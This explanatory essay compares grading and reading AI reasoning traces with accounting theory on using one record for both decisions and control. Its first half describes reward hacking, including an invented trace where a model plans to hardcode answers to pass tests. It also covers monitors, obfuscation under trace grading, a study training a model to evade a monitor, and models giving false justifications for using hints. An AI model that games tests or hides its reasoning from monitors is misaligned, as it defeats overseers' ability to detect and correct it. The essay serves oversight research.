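# Reasoning Traces as Tools for Thinking and as Instruments of Oversight

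## Reasoning traces and the three uses made of them

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer or takes an action. The answer or action is the model's output. A trace can run from a few lines to tens of thousands of words, and it often resembles a person's rough working, with drafts, corrections and dead ends.

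Developers train models to write reasoning traces because the traces help the models solve hard problems. Overseers, meaning the people, organisations or automated systems that judge whether a model behaves as its developers intend, can also read the traces to find out what a model is doing and why. Problems start with the third use, in which developers let the contents of a trace affect the model's training.

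### An example

Suppose a developer is training a model to write code. One task asks for a function that counts the working days between two dates, leaving out weekends and public holidays. The function has to pass five tests, which the model can see. Each test gives a pair of dates and the correct count.

The model's first draft handles weekends, but the holiday rules are intricate and two tests still fail. The trace continues: "The tests only use five pairs of dates. I could return the expected number for each pair and skip the holidays. Let's do that." The model then writes a function that checks whether its input matches one of the five pairs and, if so, returns the stored number. The function passes every test but is useless for any other dates. Programmers call this special-casing, and real models do it, although this example is invented.

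### Why written steps help

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nearly all leading models use an architecture called the transformer, in which information passes through a fixed stack of layers, only from earlier layers to later ones. The model adds each new token to the text, and the first layer processes the longer text on the next pass. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a result from a late layer can reach an early one only through this loop. A long enough chain of consecutive steps must therefore pass through written text at some point, so the trace acts as working memory.

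Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that without a trace, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰, which circuits can solve without getting deeper as the input grows. If the same kind of transformer may write T intermediate steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. These steps matter for tasks such as repeated squaring, in which a machine squares a number, then squares the result, and so on. It must finish each squaring before it can begin the next, so doing more work in parallel doesn't help. In the paper's experiments, traces greatly improved accuracy on tasks like this one, especially for models with few layers.

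The length of the trace matters too. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a transformer gains little expressive power when the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and more when it grows in proportion to that length.

These theorems concern what a model of fixed size can do as problems grow without limit. They don't establish how much a large model can work out on a problem of ordinary size without writing out its steps. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring this capacity as the longest computation a model can carry out without readable intermediate steps. The capacity is growing in practice. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (凤凰网科技, 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that OpenAI's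 GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

### How reinforcement learning rewards an output

Reasoning models acquire much of their skill through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and receives a numerical reward for each attempt. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese developer trained its model this way. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses, each consisting of a trace and an answer. A program scored them by comparing answers to mathematics problems with the known solutions and by running code against predefined tests. A second, equally weighted part of the reward went to responses that placed the reasoning between two markers, whatever the reasoning contained.

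The training algorithm compares each response's reward with the rewards of its group by calculating an advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, where r is the response's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Suppose that 4 of 16 responses to the working-days task pass all the tests and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0. (If all 16 use the markers properly, that part of the reward cancels out.) The mean is 0.25, so each passing response has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write responses like the four that passed and less likely to write responses like the rest.

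The adjustment covers every token in a response, including the trace. If one of the four passed by special-casing, training strengthens both the code and the reasoning that led to it, even though nobody has looked at either.

During training, the method raised the score of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early version of the model, from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 mathematics competition. Its responses also grew steadily longer, even though there was no reward for length, because longer working led to more correct answers and correct answers earned the reward.

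The method is also vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a shortcut that the task's designers did not want. In the working-days task, the designers wanted a function that counts working days, but they rewarded the results of five tests. In 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compared reward hacking to a game-playing model that finds a bug and collects points without finishing the level. DeepSeek-AI avoided using neural networks to score reasoning tasks because models learn to game such scorers. A fixed set of tests is harder to game, but it still has gaps, which special-casing exploits.

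### Thinking, reading and grading

In the working-days task, the model uses its trace to think. It writes down the failed draft, the tests that still fail and the plan to store five answers, then draws on them when it writes the code. Korbak and colleagues compare a trace in this role to a network's activations, the internal numbers that pass between its layers. Training on outputs shapes both only through what they contribute to a rewarded answer.

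Reading the trace means using it to learn what the model is doing, without affecting the model's training. An engineer who opens the trace finds the plan to skip the holidays stated plainly, partly because training did not reward the model for leaving it out. When the reward depends only on the output, a trace can contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its outputs, including an intention to misbehave. Korbak and colleagues base much of their case for reading traces on this. They cite earlier studies in which models that were exploiting a flawed reward or sabotaging a task wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage".

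Grading the trace means letting its contents raise or lower the reward. For example, the developer might subtract a point whenever a trace contains a plan to special-case the tests. A developer can also grade traces for reasons unrelated to misconduct. DeepSeek-R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese in its traces, so DeepSeek-AI added a reward when training the later DeepSeek-R1, equal to the share of the trace's words that were in the target language. The traces became more readable, but the model's performance fell slightly. For general questions with a bearing on safety, DeepSeek-AI scored the whole response, including the trace, for harmful content. OpenAI graded traces by mistake, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines its disclosure.

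Reading and grading are harder to separate than these definitions suggest. An engineer who reads the working-days trace will probably add more tests and train the model again. Although no reward depended on the trace, this removes the shortcut found in it and leaves any shortcut that didn't appear in a trace. Korbak and colleagues warn that repeating this over many training runs might put a kind of evolutionary pressure on traces.

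### Monitors

Language models produce far more text than people can read, so overseers rely on monitors. A monitor is a program, usually another language model, that reads a trace, an output or both and flags misconduct. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that such monitors are now common.

During training, a monitor can scan responses for reward hacking and pass the suspicious ones to engineers. The same monitor becomes a grader if the developer feeds its judgments into the reward. In deployment, a monitor can check a step before it takes effect, and the developer's system can then block the step, replace it with a safer one or send it to a person. A monitor can also check steps afterward. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reported that OpenAI's monitor for these agents reviews each session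 after it ends, including the agents' tool use and reasoning. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended misalignment monitoring to all external use in which the model operates tools.

A monitor that saw only the code might well catch the five stored answers in the working-days function. They would be harder to catch if the model had spread them through a large program or presented them as a cache of earlier results, but the trace would still contain the plan. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes reading traces as potentially far more effective than reading actions and outputs alone.

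That advantage depends on the trace containing something useful. In the coding experiments of *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a monitor caught reward hacking when the trace included a draft of the solution, but did poorly when the trace had shrunk to a few short phrases. A much stronger monitor did only slightly better. Long traces can also be uninformative. Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a planted hint pointed to. The models took the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned it in less than 2% of traces, often writing out a false justification instead. This result may not carry over to harder work, because these were 2025 models answering multiple-choice questions that they could probably have answered without a trace.

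### Obfuscation

Obfuscation is a change in the trace that hides a behaviour from the reader while the behaviour continues. Rewards alone can produce it, without any intention to deceive.

Suppose that, of the four responses that pass among the 16, two are genuine solutions and two are special-cased functions. The trace for one special-cased function contains a plan to special-case, and the trace for the other does not contain one. The developer now starts grading the traces and cancels the reward of any response whose trace contains such a plan. The response with the open plan drops from an advantage of +1.7 to about −0.5, so training makes responses like it rarer. The response with the unmentioned shortcut rises to about +2, the same as the genuine solutions.

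What the model learns then depends on whether it produces real solutions or unmentioned shortcuts more often. If the task is too hard for the model to solve properly, unmentioned shortcuts are the only successes that training can reinforce.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a model of this kind. They trained a small coding model to pass the tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its trace. They used a second set of tests, hidden from the model, to distinguish real solutions from hacks. The version they studied hacked 86.3% of the time, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the hacks. They chose that version because it hid its failures, so the figures show how bad obfuscation can get but are little evidence of how often it arises.

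### A fragile opportunity

The best-known statement of the problem is a July 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, who called readable traces a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Its roughly forty authors came from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and from AISI, universities and independent research groups.

The opportunity to oversee models by reading their reasoning traces has two sources. On hard enough tasks a model has to write its reasoning down, and on easier ones it often does so anyway. The paper puts much more trust in the first, since a model could stop writing down reasoning when it doesn't have to. It also concedes that even when a model has to write its reasoning down, only some of it is guaranteed to appear in the trace, and the incriminating part might stay in the activations.

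They saw several ways to lose the opportunity. One is grading the traces. Another is more reinforcement learning on outputs, which does not reward a model for keeping its trace in legible English. Training outputs to look good can also affect the trace indirectly, because the same network writes both. Finally, new architectures might let models reason at length in internal numbers instead of words.

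Their requests were fairly mild. They asked developers to measure the monitorability of their models (roughly, how well an overseer can tell from the evidence what a model is doing), publish the results, and weigh them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training. They did not ask for a ban on grading. They thought it plausible that supervising a model's reasoning could make it substantially safer, and said a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a dramatic gain in safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the same position six months later in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026).

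The warning has held up. In September 2026, safety researchers said GPT-6 Astra appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) covers the debate. OpenAI, whose chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had co-written the position paper, confirmed the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more capable.

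Developers cannot easily stop that growth, but they can choose whether to grade the trace. That choice should depend on whether grading makes the trace worse evidence of what the model is doing and whether it makes the model think worse. Grading can have one effect without the other. A model that learns to special-case tests without mentioning it still passes them, but its overseer can no longer see the special-casing in the trace. DeepSeek-AI's reward for sticking to one language had the opposite result, making traces easier to read but answers slightly less often right.

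## Information for deciding and information for control in accounting theory

Accounting theorists have studied a similar choice since the 1970s. Firms collect figures on costs, sales and stock to help people make better decisions, and they use many of the same figures to judge and pay managers. A manager who expects a figure to affect their bonus has a reason to work harder, but also to make the figure look better than it should.

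### Two roles for one figure

In *Cost Determination* (1976), the accounting scholars Joel Demski and Gerald Feltham distinguished two roles of information. In its decision-facilitating role, information reduces someone's uncertainty before they make a decision. *Information Evaluation Behavior in a Competitive Environment*, which cites the book, calls this one of the principal roles of accounting information. In its decision-influencing role, information is used to evaluate and reward people, and it changes what they do because they know they will be evaluated.

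Shop managers in a chain of bakeries might record the number of unsold loaves each evening. A manager who finds 40 left over bakes fewer the next day, so the record helps with that decision. If head office then announces a bonus for shops with little waste, managers may plan more carefully, as head office intends. But they may also bake so few loaves that the shelves are empty by noon, which makes their decisions worse, or write off unsold loaves as gifts to charity, which makes the record worse evidence of waste. Grading a reasoning trace raises the same two worries.

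A distorted figure can be useful for control but misleading for decisions. *The role of management as a user of accounting information* (Eierle and Schultze, 2013) gives the example of a principal who wants to stop a driver from speeding and sets the speedometer to read 20% too high. A driver doing 100 km/h sees 120 and slows down. But the driver also needs the speedometer to judge bends and estimate arrival times, and the reading is now wrong for those purposes.

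The two roles also call for different kinds of information. Miller and Oldroyd, in *An Economics Perspective on Financial Reporting Objectives*, point out that information for a decision must arrive in time to help with it, whereas information for evaluation can arrive afterward. An audited figure for last year's waste can't improve last year's baking, but a manager who knew the audit was coming may have baked more carefully. Verification matters more for evaluation, since a court can't enforce a bonus based on a number that nobody can check. For a decision about how much flour to buy, an unverifiable forecast may still be a good guide.

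### The hidden-action model

Economists analyse the decision-influencing role with the hidden-action model, also called the moral hazard model. A principal, such as an owner, hires an agent, such as a manager, whose effort the principal can't observe. Leitner and Wall (2019), in *Decision-facilitating information in hidden-action setups*, describe the order of events. The principal offers a contract, the agent accepts or refuses it, and an agent who accepts chooses how hard to work. Chance also affects the outcome, which both parties then see and divide. The principal therefore can't infer from a poor outcome alone that the agent made too little effort.

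Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, gave the model its standard form. The outcome x, measured in money, depends on the agent's effort a and on luck. The contract pays the agent s(x), and the principal keeps the rest. The agent's utility is U(s) − V(a), the benefit of pay minus the burden of effort. The principal chooses the contract that is best for her, subject to two constraints. The agent must expect to do at least as well as he could elsewhere, and the effort she counts on must be the effort he would choose under that contract.

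If the agent didn't mind risk, he could keep the whole outcome in return for a fixed payment to the principal. He would then bear the full consequences of his effort and choose it well. Holmstrom assumes instead that the agent dislikes risk. Tying his pay to the outcome still motivates him, but it also exposes him to luck, and the principal has to compensate him for that exposure.

When the principal is indifferent to risk, the best contract satisfies

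1 / U′(s(x)) = λ + μ · fₐ(x, a) / f(x, a).

Here f(x, a) is the probability density of outcome x at effort a, and fₐ is the rate at which that density changes as effort rises. The ratio fₐ/f is positive for outcomes that more effort would make more likely and negative for outcomes it would make less likely. The constant λ sets the general level of pay, and μ sets how strongly pay responds to the ratio. The agent therefore earns most for the outcomes that are the strongest evidence of hard work.

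Holmstrom illustrates this with a repairman whose effort equals the average time a machine runs before it breaks down. If the owner could observe effort, she would pay a flat fee of 1/4 and ask for an effort of 1. When she can't observe it, the best contract pays (1/4 + x/2)², where x is the time the machine actually runs. The repairman gets 1/16 if it breaks down at once and more than 1/4 if it runs longer than 1/2. He chooses an effort of only 1/2, and Holmstrom's measure of the two parties' combined welfare falls from 3/4 to 9/16.

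### When an extra signal belongs in the contract

Suppose that both parties can also observe a signal y, such as a supervisor's notes. Holmstrom asked when a contract that uses both x and y can make both parties strictly better off than one that uses x alone. His answer is that it can do so unless the joint density of x and y takes the form

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a).

In this expression, effort appears only in h, which doesn't contain y, so someone who already knows the outcome would learn nothing more about effort from the signal. Statisticians call x a sufficient statistic in this case. In every other case, the signal carries additional information about effort, and the best contract uses it. This result became known as the informativeness principle.

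A signal can meet the condition without being directly about effort. In an extension of the repairman example, the machine can also stop because a component outside the repairman's control fails, and y records which component failed. For the same running time, the best contract pays him more if the failed component wasn't his responsibility. If nobody can tell which component failed, he bears the risk of both, and inducing the same effort costs more.

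The principle applies even to very noisy signals, which is surprising when the agent dislikes risk. It holds because making pay depend very slightly on y adds almost no burden of risk, while the effect on incentives is proportionally larger. Holmstrom concludes that even the most casual supervision can benefit both parties.

He notes that the condition determines whether a signal has any value, but not whether that value would cover the cost of collecting it. He also notes that an informative signal may be useless if the parties use only simple contracts, such as a fixed rate per unit. His derivation relies on a mathematical shortcut for describing the agent's choice, and the principle can fail where that shortcut is invalid. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* finds that such failures depend on rare coincidences among the parameters, provided the signal is informative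 in a suitably broad sense.

Two other assumptions matter more when a firm uses one figure for both roles. In Holmstrom's model, the principal uses y only to set pay, not to make later decisions. The agent cannot tamper with y and can change it only through effort. Theorists have since dropped both assumptions.

### Decisions and stewardship

In accounting, stewardship is managers' responsibility to account to owners for the resources in their care. In *Accounting for Stewardship*, Gjesdal (1981) distinguished the demand for stewardship information from the demand for decision-making information, and showed that the best information system for one purpose need not be the best for the other.

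An example shows how the ranking can reverse. A shop's sales equal the manager's effort plus local demand, and demand has a variance of 4. The owner can have either a sales report or a mystery shopper's score, which equals the manager's effort plus a random error with a variance of 1. She is thinking of opening a second shop on the same street. She wrote the manager's contract, so she can work out how hard he will choose to work, subtract his effort from the sales figure, and learn demand exactly. The mystery shopper's score contains no information about demand, so the sales report is better for deciding whether to open the second shop.

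The score is a better basis for paying the manager. One more unit of effort raises sales and the score by the same amount, but a bonus based on sales exposes him to four times as much random variance.

The score is valuable even though the owner could predict the manager's effort without it. The manager puts in that effort partly because he knows the owner will see the score, and the same contract would not work without it. Holmstrom acknowledges in a footnote that it isn't quite accurate to speak of inferring effort from results, because the principal can already deduce what a rational agent will do. Miller and Oldroyd make the more general point that information can deter bad behaviour without changing anyone's beliefs about investment opportunities.

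The distinction has caused disputes outside economic theory. In 2010, the boards that write international and US accounting standards treated stewardship as part of informing investors' decisions, not as a separate objective. Miller and Oldroyd report that about 86% of respondents to the consultation had opposed this, and argue that the boards disregarded how accounts affect managers' incentives.

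The owner of the shop would do best with both reports. In the 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell showed that one information system is at least as good as another for every possible decision exactly when someone could produce the second system's signals by adding noise to the first's. In *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, Xia (2025) reviews work showing that such a system is also at least as good for motivating an agent, provided that the agent's effort doesn't affect his attitude to risk. The converse doesn't hold. Xia derives a less demanding ordering, based on the cost of providing incentives, that ranks some pairs of systems that Blackwell's ordering can't. The two orderings are the same when the world has only two possible states.

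Under these assumptions, more information never makes the principal worse off if she uses it for only one of the two purposes. Gjesdal's conflict arises when the principal has to choose between systems that each contain information the other lacks.

### When knowing less is better

Arya, Glover and Sivaramakrishnan (1997), in *The Interaction between Decision and Control Problems and the Value of Information*, model a principal who uses one information system for two problems. In the decision problem, she uses the information to choose her own action. In the control problem, she uses it to motivate an agent. Neither party can commit to an action in the contract, a situation known as double moral hazard. More public information is better for either problem alone, but they found that when the principal faces both, she can do better with a system that leaves out some of it.

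In an invented example, a company opens a shop whose success is worth 1,000 to the owner. Demand is equally likely to be strong or weak. The manager either works hard, which costs him the equivalent of 7, or coasts. The owner can send a team to help at a cost of 60, but help makes no difference when demand is strong. The owner can promise the manager a bonus but can't fine him, and their contract can't specify whether the owner will send help. The chances of success are as follows.

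| Demand | Owner's help | Manager works | Manager coasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Makes no difference | 90% | 80% |
| Weak | No | 80% | 20% |
| Weak | Yes | 90% | 80% |

The owner can arrange for a public demand report, which arrives after the manager has chosen his effort but before she decides whether to help. The bonus can depend on the report.

If the manager works hard without a bonus, the owner's only problem is deciding whether to help. When she doesn't know demand, help raises the chance of success by only 5 percentage points on average. That increase is worth 50 and help costs 60, so she doesn't help and expects to make 850. With the demand report, she can choose to help only when demand is weak, when help adds 100 and costs 60. Her expected profit rises to 870.

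If help isn't available, only the control problem remains. Without the report, hard work raises the average chance of success from 50% to 85%. A bonus of 20 is just enough to persuade the manager to work hard, since doing so raises the expected bonus by 7 (35% of 20). The owner pays the bonus 85% of the time, at an average cost of 17, which leaves her 833. With the report, she can pay the bonus only for success in a weak market, which is much stronger evidence of hard work. The average cost of the bonus falls to about 9, leaving her about 841.

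When both problems are present, the report leaves the owner worse off. The manager knows that she will send help whenever she learns that demand is weak. Hard work now raises the chance of success by only 10 percentage points, whatever the demand, so he needs a bonus of 70 to make it worthwhile. The owner pays an average of 63 in bonuses and 30 for help, which leaves her 807. Without the report she makes 833, because she has no reason to send help and the manager can't count on it. Her other options with the report are to let him slack off, which leaves her 770, or to promise a bonus so large that she would no longer gain by sending help, which leaves her 690.

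If the owner could keep a promise never to help, she would make about 841 with the report. The promise isn't credible, because by the time she learns that demand is weak, the manager has already chosen his effort and helping is profitable. Without the report, she can't tell when helping would be profitable. This is why Arya and colleagues call less information a substitute for commitment. The drawback is that neither her action nor the manager's pay can depend on information she doesn't have.

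The result depends on how the two parties' actions combine. In the example, help adds 60 points if the manager coasts and 10 if he works, so expecting help weakens his reason to work. In an earlier version of the paper, Arya and colleagues say that more information is still preferable if the agent's and the principal's actions are complements in how they affect the joint measure of performance. The actions in the example would be complements if help in a weak market still added 10 points when the manager works but added nothing when he coasts. Expecting help would then strengthen his reason to work. The owner could motivate him with a bonus of 20 for success in a weak market, at an average cost of 9, and she would make 861 with the report.

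A model by Kawamura (2026) has a similar structure, except that the disclosure concerns the principal's own action. Full disclosure can discourage worthwhile effort, but it is never worse than partial disclosure if the principal can commit to a rule for choosing her action.

### Evaluating a manager and revising beliefs

The demand report in this example was accurate however the owner used it. *Using delegation and control systems to mitigate the trade-off* (Narayanan and Davila, 1998) studies a signal whose accuracy depends on its use. The principal uses the signal both to evaluate an agent's performance and to revise her beliefs about an investment.

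A firm that uses the same signal to evaluate a manager and to decide on an investment faces two trade-offs. Using the signal for evaluation directly changes how informative it is about the investment. It also leads the manager to manipulate the signal, which makes it less informative. For instance, early sales of a new product depend on demand and on how hard the manager promotes it. A bonus on sales changes the amount of promotion, so the same sales figure now implies a different level of demand. The manager may also bring forward orders from the next quarter, which makes the figure overstate demand.

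Narayanan and Davila show that the principal can do better in any of three ways. She can leave the investment decision to the agent, who knows how much he has manipulated the signal. She can set up more than one control system, so that she doesn't rely on one figure for everything. Or she can evaluate the agent using the investment's eventual outcome, which gives him a stake in a sound decision. Each approach leads to a different contract, with different levels of effort and manipulation.

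### A report that the manager can alter

A small model shows when manipulation destroys information. A manager knows the true profit x and reports r = x + m, where m is the amount he adds. He receives b for each unit of reported profit. Adding m causes him disutility of m²/(2k), which may come from trouble, risk of discovery or guilt. The parameter k measures how easily he can manipulate the report.

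The manager chooses m to maximise b(x + m) − m²/(2k). One more unit of m earns him b and costs him m/k, so he stops when the two are equal, at m = bk. His report is therefore r = x + bk.

If the evaluator knows k, the manipulation doesn't make the report less informative, because she can subtract bk and recover x exactly, however large the bonus. For example, with b = 2 and k = 3, a report of 16 means a true profit of 10.

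Manipulation is still wasteful, since it costs the manager b²k/2. He can't avoid this cost by being honest, because the evaluator would subtract bk anyway and underestimate the profit. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 6*, uses this to explain why managers manipulate earnings even when investors expect it. Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, works through the equivalent model of a manager reporting to investors. The investors lose no information, but the manager still bears the cost of the distortion.

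If the evaluator doesn't know k, she can't make the correction. With b = 2, a report of 14 could come from a manager with a true profit of 12 and k = 1, or from one with a true profit of 10 and k = 2. Suppose that k varies independently of x. The variance of the reports is then Var(x) + b²Var(k), and the share that reflects true profit is

Var(x) / (Var(x) + b²Var(k)).

With both variances equal to 1, the share falls quickly as the bonus rises.

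| Pay per unit reported (b) | Variance from true profit | Variance from manipulation | Share reflecting true profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1/5 |

The share is also the R² of a linear regression of x on r, the usual measure of how well one quantity predicts another. The average of k doesn't appear in the formula because the evaluator can allow for exaggeration if every manager exaggerates by the same amount. She loses information when managers differ in ways she can't see.

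The best-known published model of this kind is by Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia (2000), and Nguyen (2015), in *Reporting Bias*, sets out its workings. In their model, investors don't know how much the manager wants to raise the share price, or even whether he wants to raise it at all. The manager maximises zP − cm²/2, where P is the share price, c is the cost of manipulation and z is the strength of his motive, which only he knows. Investors set the price at P = βr + α, so β measures how strongly they respond to his report. He adds m = βz/c. If the firm's value and the motive z each have a variance of 1, and there is no other noise, then

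β = 1 / (1 + β²/c²).

When c = 1, β is about 0.68, so the price rises by 68 cents for each extra dollar of reported value. When manipulation is half as costly, β falls to 0.5. If investors knew z, β would be 1. In this model, investors who trust a report less also give the manager less reason to distort it, which partly limits the damage. Jiang notes that evidence from US rules on disclosing executive pay supports the prediction that investors respond more to earnings when they know more about managers' incentives.

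Higher stakes don't always make a report less informative. Smith describes a 2004 variant by Ronald Dye and Sri Sridhar in which the manager chooses his report r to maximise P − (r − e − u)², where P is the firm's price, e is its true earnings and u is a random amount that only he knows. He reports r = e + u + β/2, where β is how strongly the price responds to the report. A stronger response adds the same amount to every report, so investors can subtract it, and the noise from u stays the same. Higher stakes make reports less informative only if managers differ in how strongly they respond to the stakes and the evaluator can't tell who responds more.

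The simple model leaves out the usual purpose of a bonus, which is to encourage effort. Suppose the manager can also raise profit by e through honest effort, at a cost to him of e²/2. He chooses e = b, which the evaluator can predict and subtract, so effort doesn't make the report less informative about x. If k is 1 on average, the gain from effort minus the costs of effort and manipulation is b − b². This is greatest at b = 1/2, where only 4/5 of the variance in the manager's report reflects x. An evaluator who also needs the report for other decisions should choose a smaller bonus.

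*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) applies the same reasoning to an evaluator who cares only about accuracy. It relates the problem to Goodhart's law, often stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target." The evaluator makes a decision that should match x, such as how much to lend, and people manipulate their data in proportion to the weight she puts on it. If she keeps re-estimating the best weight from new data, she may settle on one that is best for the data it produces. With both variances equal to 1, that weight is about 0.68, as it was for the investors.

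She can do better by committing to a lower weight. At 0.59, people manipulate less, and her average squared error falls from 0.32 to 0.29, compared with 1 if she ignored the data. But once the less manipulated data have arrived, the most accurate weight to put on them is 0.74. If people expect her to switch to it, they will manipulate more from the start.

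## Organisations that used one record for two purposes, and how far models resemble them

Accounting theory explains how judging people by a record can damage the record, but not how often this happens. Evidence from a US tax reform and a survey of company accountants suggests that such damage occurs in real organisations. The Federal Reserve seems to have both gained and lost when it began publishing its deliberations. General Electric and the US aviation authorities tried to separate learning from judgement. The benefits of doing so are plausible but harder to measure.

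### Tax accounts and investor accounts

A large US company calculates its income twice, once for its financial accounts and once for tax. Hanlon (2021) explains in *The Possible Weakening of Financial Accounting from Tax Reforms* that managers use financial accounts to tell shareholders and lenders how the company is doing. Governments use taxable income to raise revenue, and often to encourage things such as investment. The two calculations follow different rules, so the figures can be far apart in the same year.

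Some reformers want companies to report the same income figure to shareholders and tax authorities, an arrangement called book-tax conformity. They argue that the temptations to overstate and understate income would cancel out, because overstating it to impress shareholders would raise a company's tax and understating it to save tax would disappoint shareholders. Opponents expect that companies would report less income than they should and that investors would lose information that managers now give them.

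Hanlon, Maydew and Shevlin (2008), in *An unintended consequence of book-tax conformity*, tested this on firms that the law forced to change how they calculated taxable income. The firms had to switch from the cash method, which counts money when it changes hands, to the accrual method, which counts income when the firm earns it and which financial accounts already followed. Blaylock, Gaertner and Shevlin trace the switch to the Tax Reform Act of 1986. Afterward, the firms' earnings became less informative to investors than those of unaffected control firms.

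This is good evidence of harm because the law, rather than the firms, changed how the figures were used. But it comes from an unusual group of firms, and their two sets of accounts became more alike but not identical. A later review by Hanlon, an open critic of conformity, finds that other evidence generally points the same way, with companies deferring more income and markets losing information.

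The question has come up again with a 15% US minimum tax on the financial accounting income of large corporations. *Investor Perceptions of the Corporate Alternative Minimum Tax* reports that the shares of targeted firms did worse than others around key steps in the law's passage. That suggests investors expected the tax to be costly, but it doesn't show whether the firms' earnings became less informative.

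Evidence from people who use accounts is more reassuring. Cascino, Clatworthy and colleagues interviewed 81 investment professionals from 16 countries for *The Usefulness of Financial Accounting Information* and showed them the accounts of a fictional firm. They asked some to value the firm and others to evaluate its managers, and varied whether the managers' pay depended on the accounts. Those evaluating managers found the accounts less relevant, which fits Gjesdal's result that the two purposes call for different information. But linking pay to the accounts had no detectable effect on how useful participants thought the accounts were.

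A second experiment asked 833 professionals to build their own measure of earnings from items in an income statement. The pay link again made no detectable difference, but poor corporate governance made the professionals less willing to use figures over which managers had more discretion.

These experiments measured how people use accounts, not how accurate the accounts are. Cascino and colleagues say there is overwhelming evidence that bonuses encourage managers to manipulate earnings. Investors may know roughly how much to allow for manipulation, and so lose little, or they may not be thinking about it.

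### Accountants with two duties

Many large companies place an accountant called a controller in each business unit. Rouwelaar, Bots and De Loo (2017) describe two roles for this person. In the support role, the controller helps local managers find profitable strategies. In the control role, the controller is responsible for accurate financial reports and sound internal checks. Emphasising one role can make the controller less effective in the other.

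*Balancing the dual responsibilities of business unit controllers* (Maas and Matejka, 2009) argued that giving more weight to controllers' control role could increase misreporting, because controllers with conflicting or unclear duties may become more tolerant of it. Maas and Matejka conducted interviews and surveyed 134 controllers. Those whose jobs put more emphasis on the control role reported more conflict and ambiguity, and both were associated with more misreporting in the business unit.

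The results fit the theory, but a survey can't establish whether the stronger control or the poor reporting came first. Head offices may demand more control from units whose data are already poor. The finding also concerns a chain of associations, so it doesn't settle whether stronger control makes reporting worse overall. Stronger control could increase misreporting through role conflict while reducing it in other ways.

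### Publishing the Federal Reserve's deliberations

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, while the Federal Reserve was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that it had kept typed transcripts all along. The FOMC soon agreed to publish them after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to future meetings.

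Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned Congress that members of the Fed's policy committee would stop voicing half-formed ideas if they expected to see them in print. He feared that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements." Once the record was published, outsiders could use what members said while thinking aloud to judge each member's expertise.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, set out to measure two opposing effects. Members who expect outsiders to judge them may prepare more thoroughly, which economists call discipline. But members who are unsure of their expertise may avoid standing out, which is called conformity.

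The researchers compared the four years before the change with the four years after, following the 19 members serving at the time. They counted words, statements, questions and numbers, and used a statistical model to sort the language into 40 topics. They also separated each meeting's economic discussion, where members present prepared views, from its policy discussion, where members respond to the chairman's proposal and to each other.

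| Average change per member after November 1993 | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% | +30% |
| Statements | No clear change | −16% |
| Questions | No clear change | −29% |
| Numbers mentioned | +53% | +45% |

The meetings became more scripted. Members spoke at greater length and cited more data, but in the policy discussion they asked fewer questions and spoke less often.

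Other things changed in the same period, including the economy and the way staff edited the transcripts. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared members with different amounts of experience in the Federal Reserve system. Newcomers have more to gain or lose from a public record, because outsiders know less about them. If concern for reputation caused the changes, newcomers should have reacted more.

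Relative to a colleague with 20 more years of experience, a newcomer's use of numbers in the economic discussion rose by 48% of the earlier average. Newcomers also raised a wider range of topics there. In the policy discussion, they cut back more on statements (by 34%) and questions (by 52%), kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language. When the researchers reran the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, almost none of these differences appeared.

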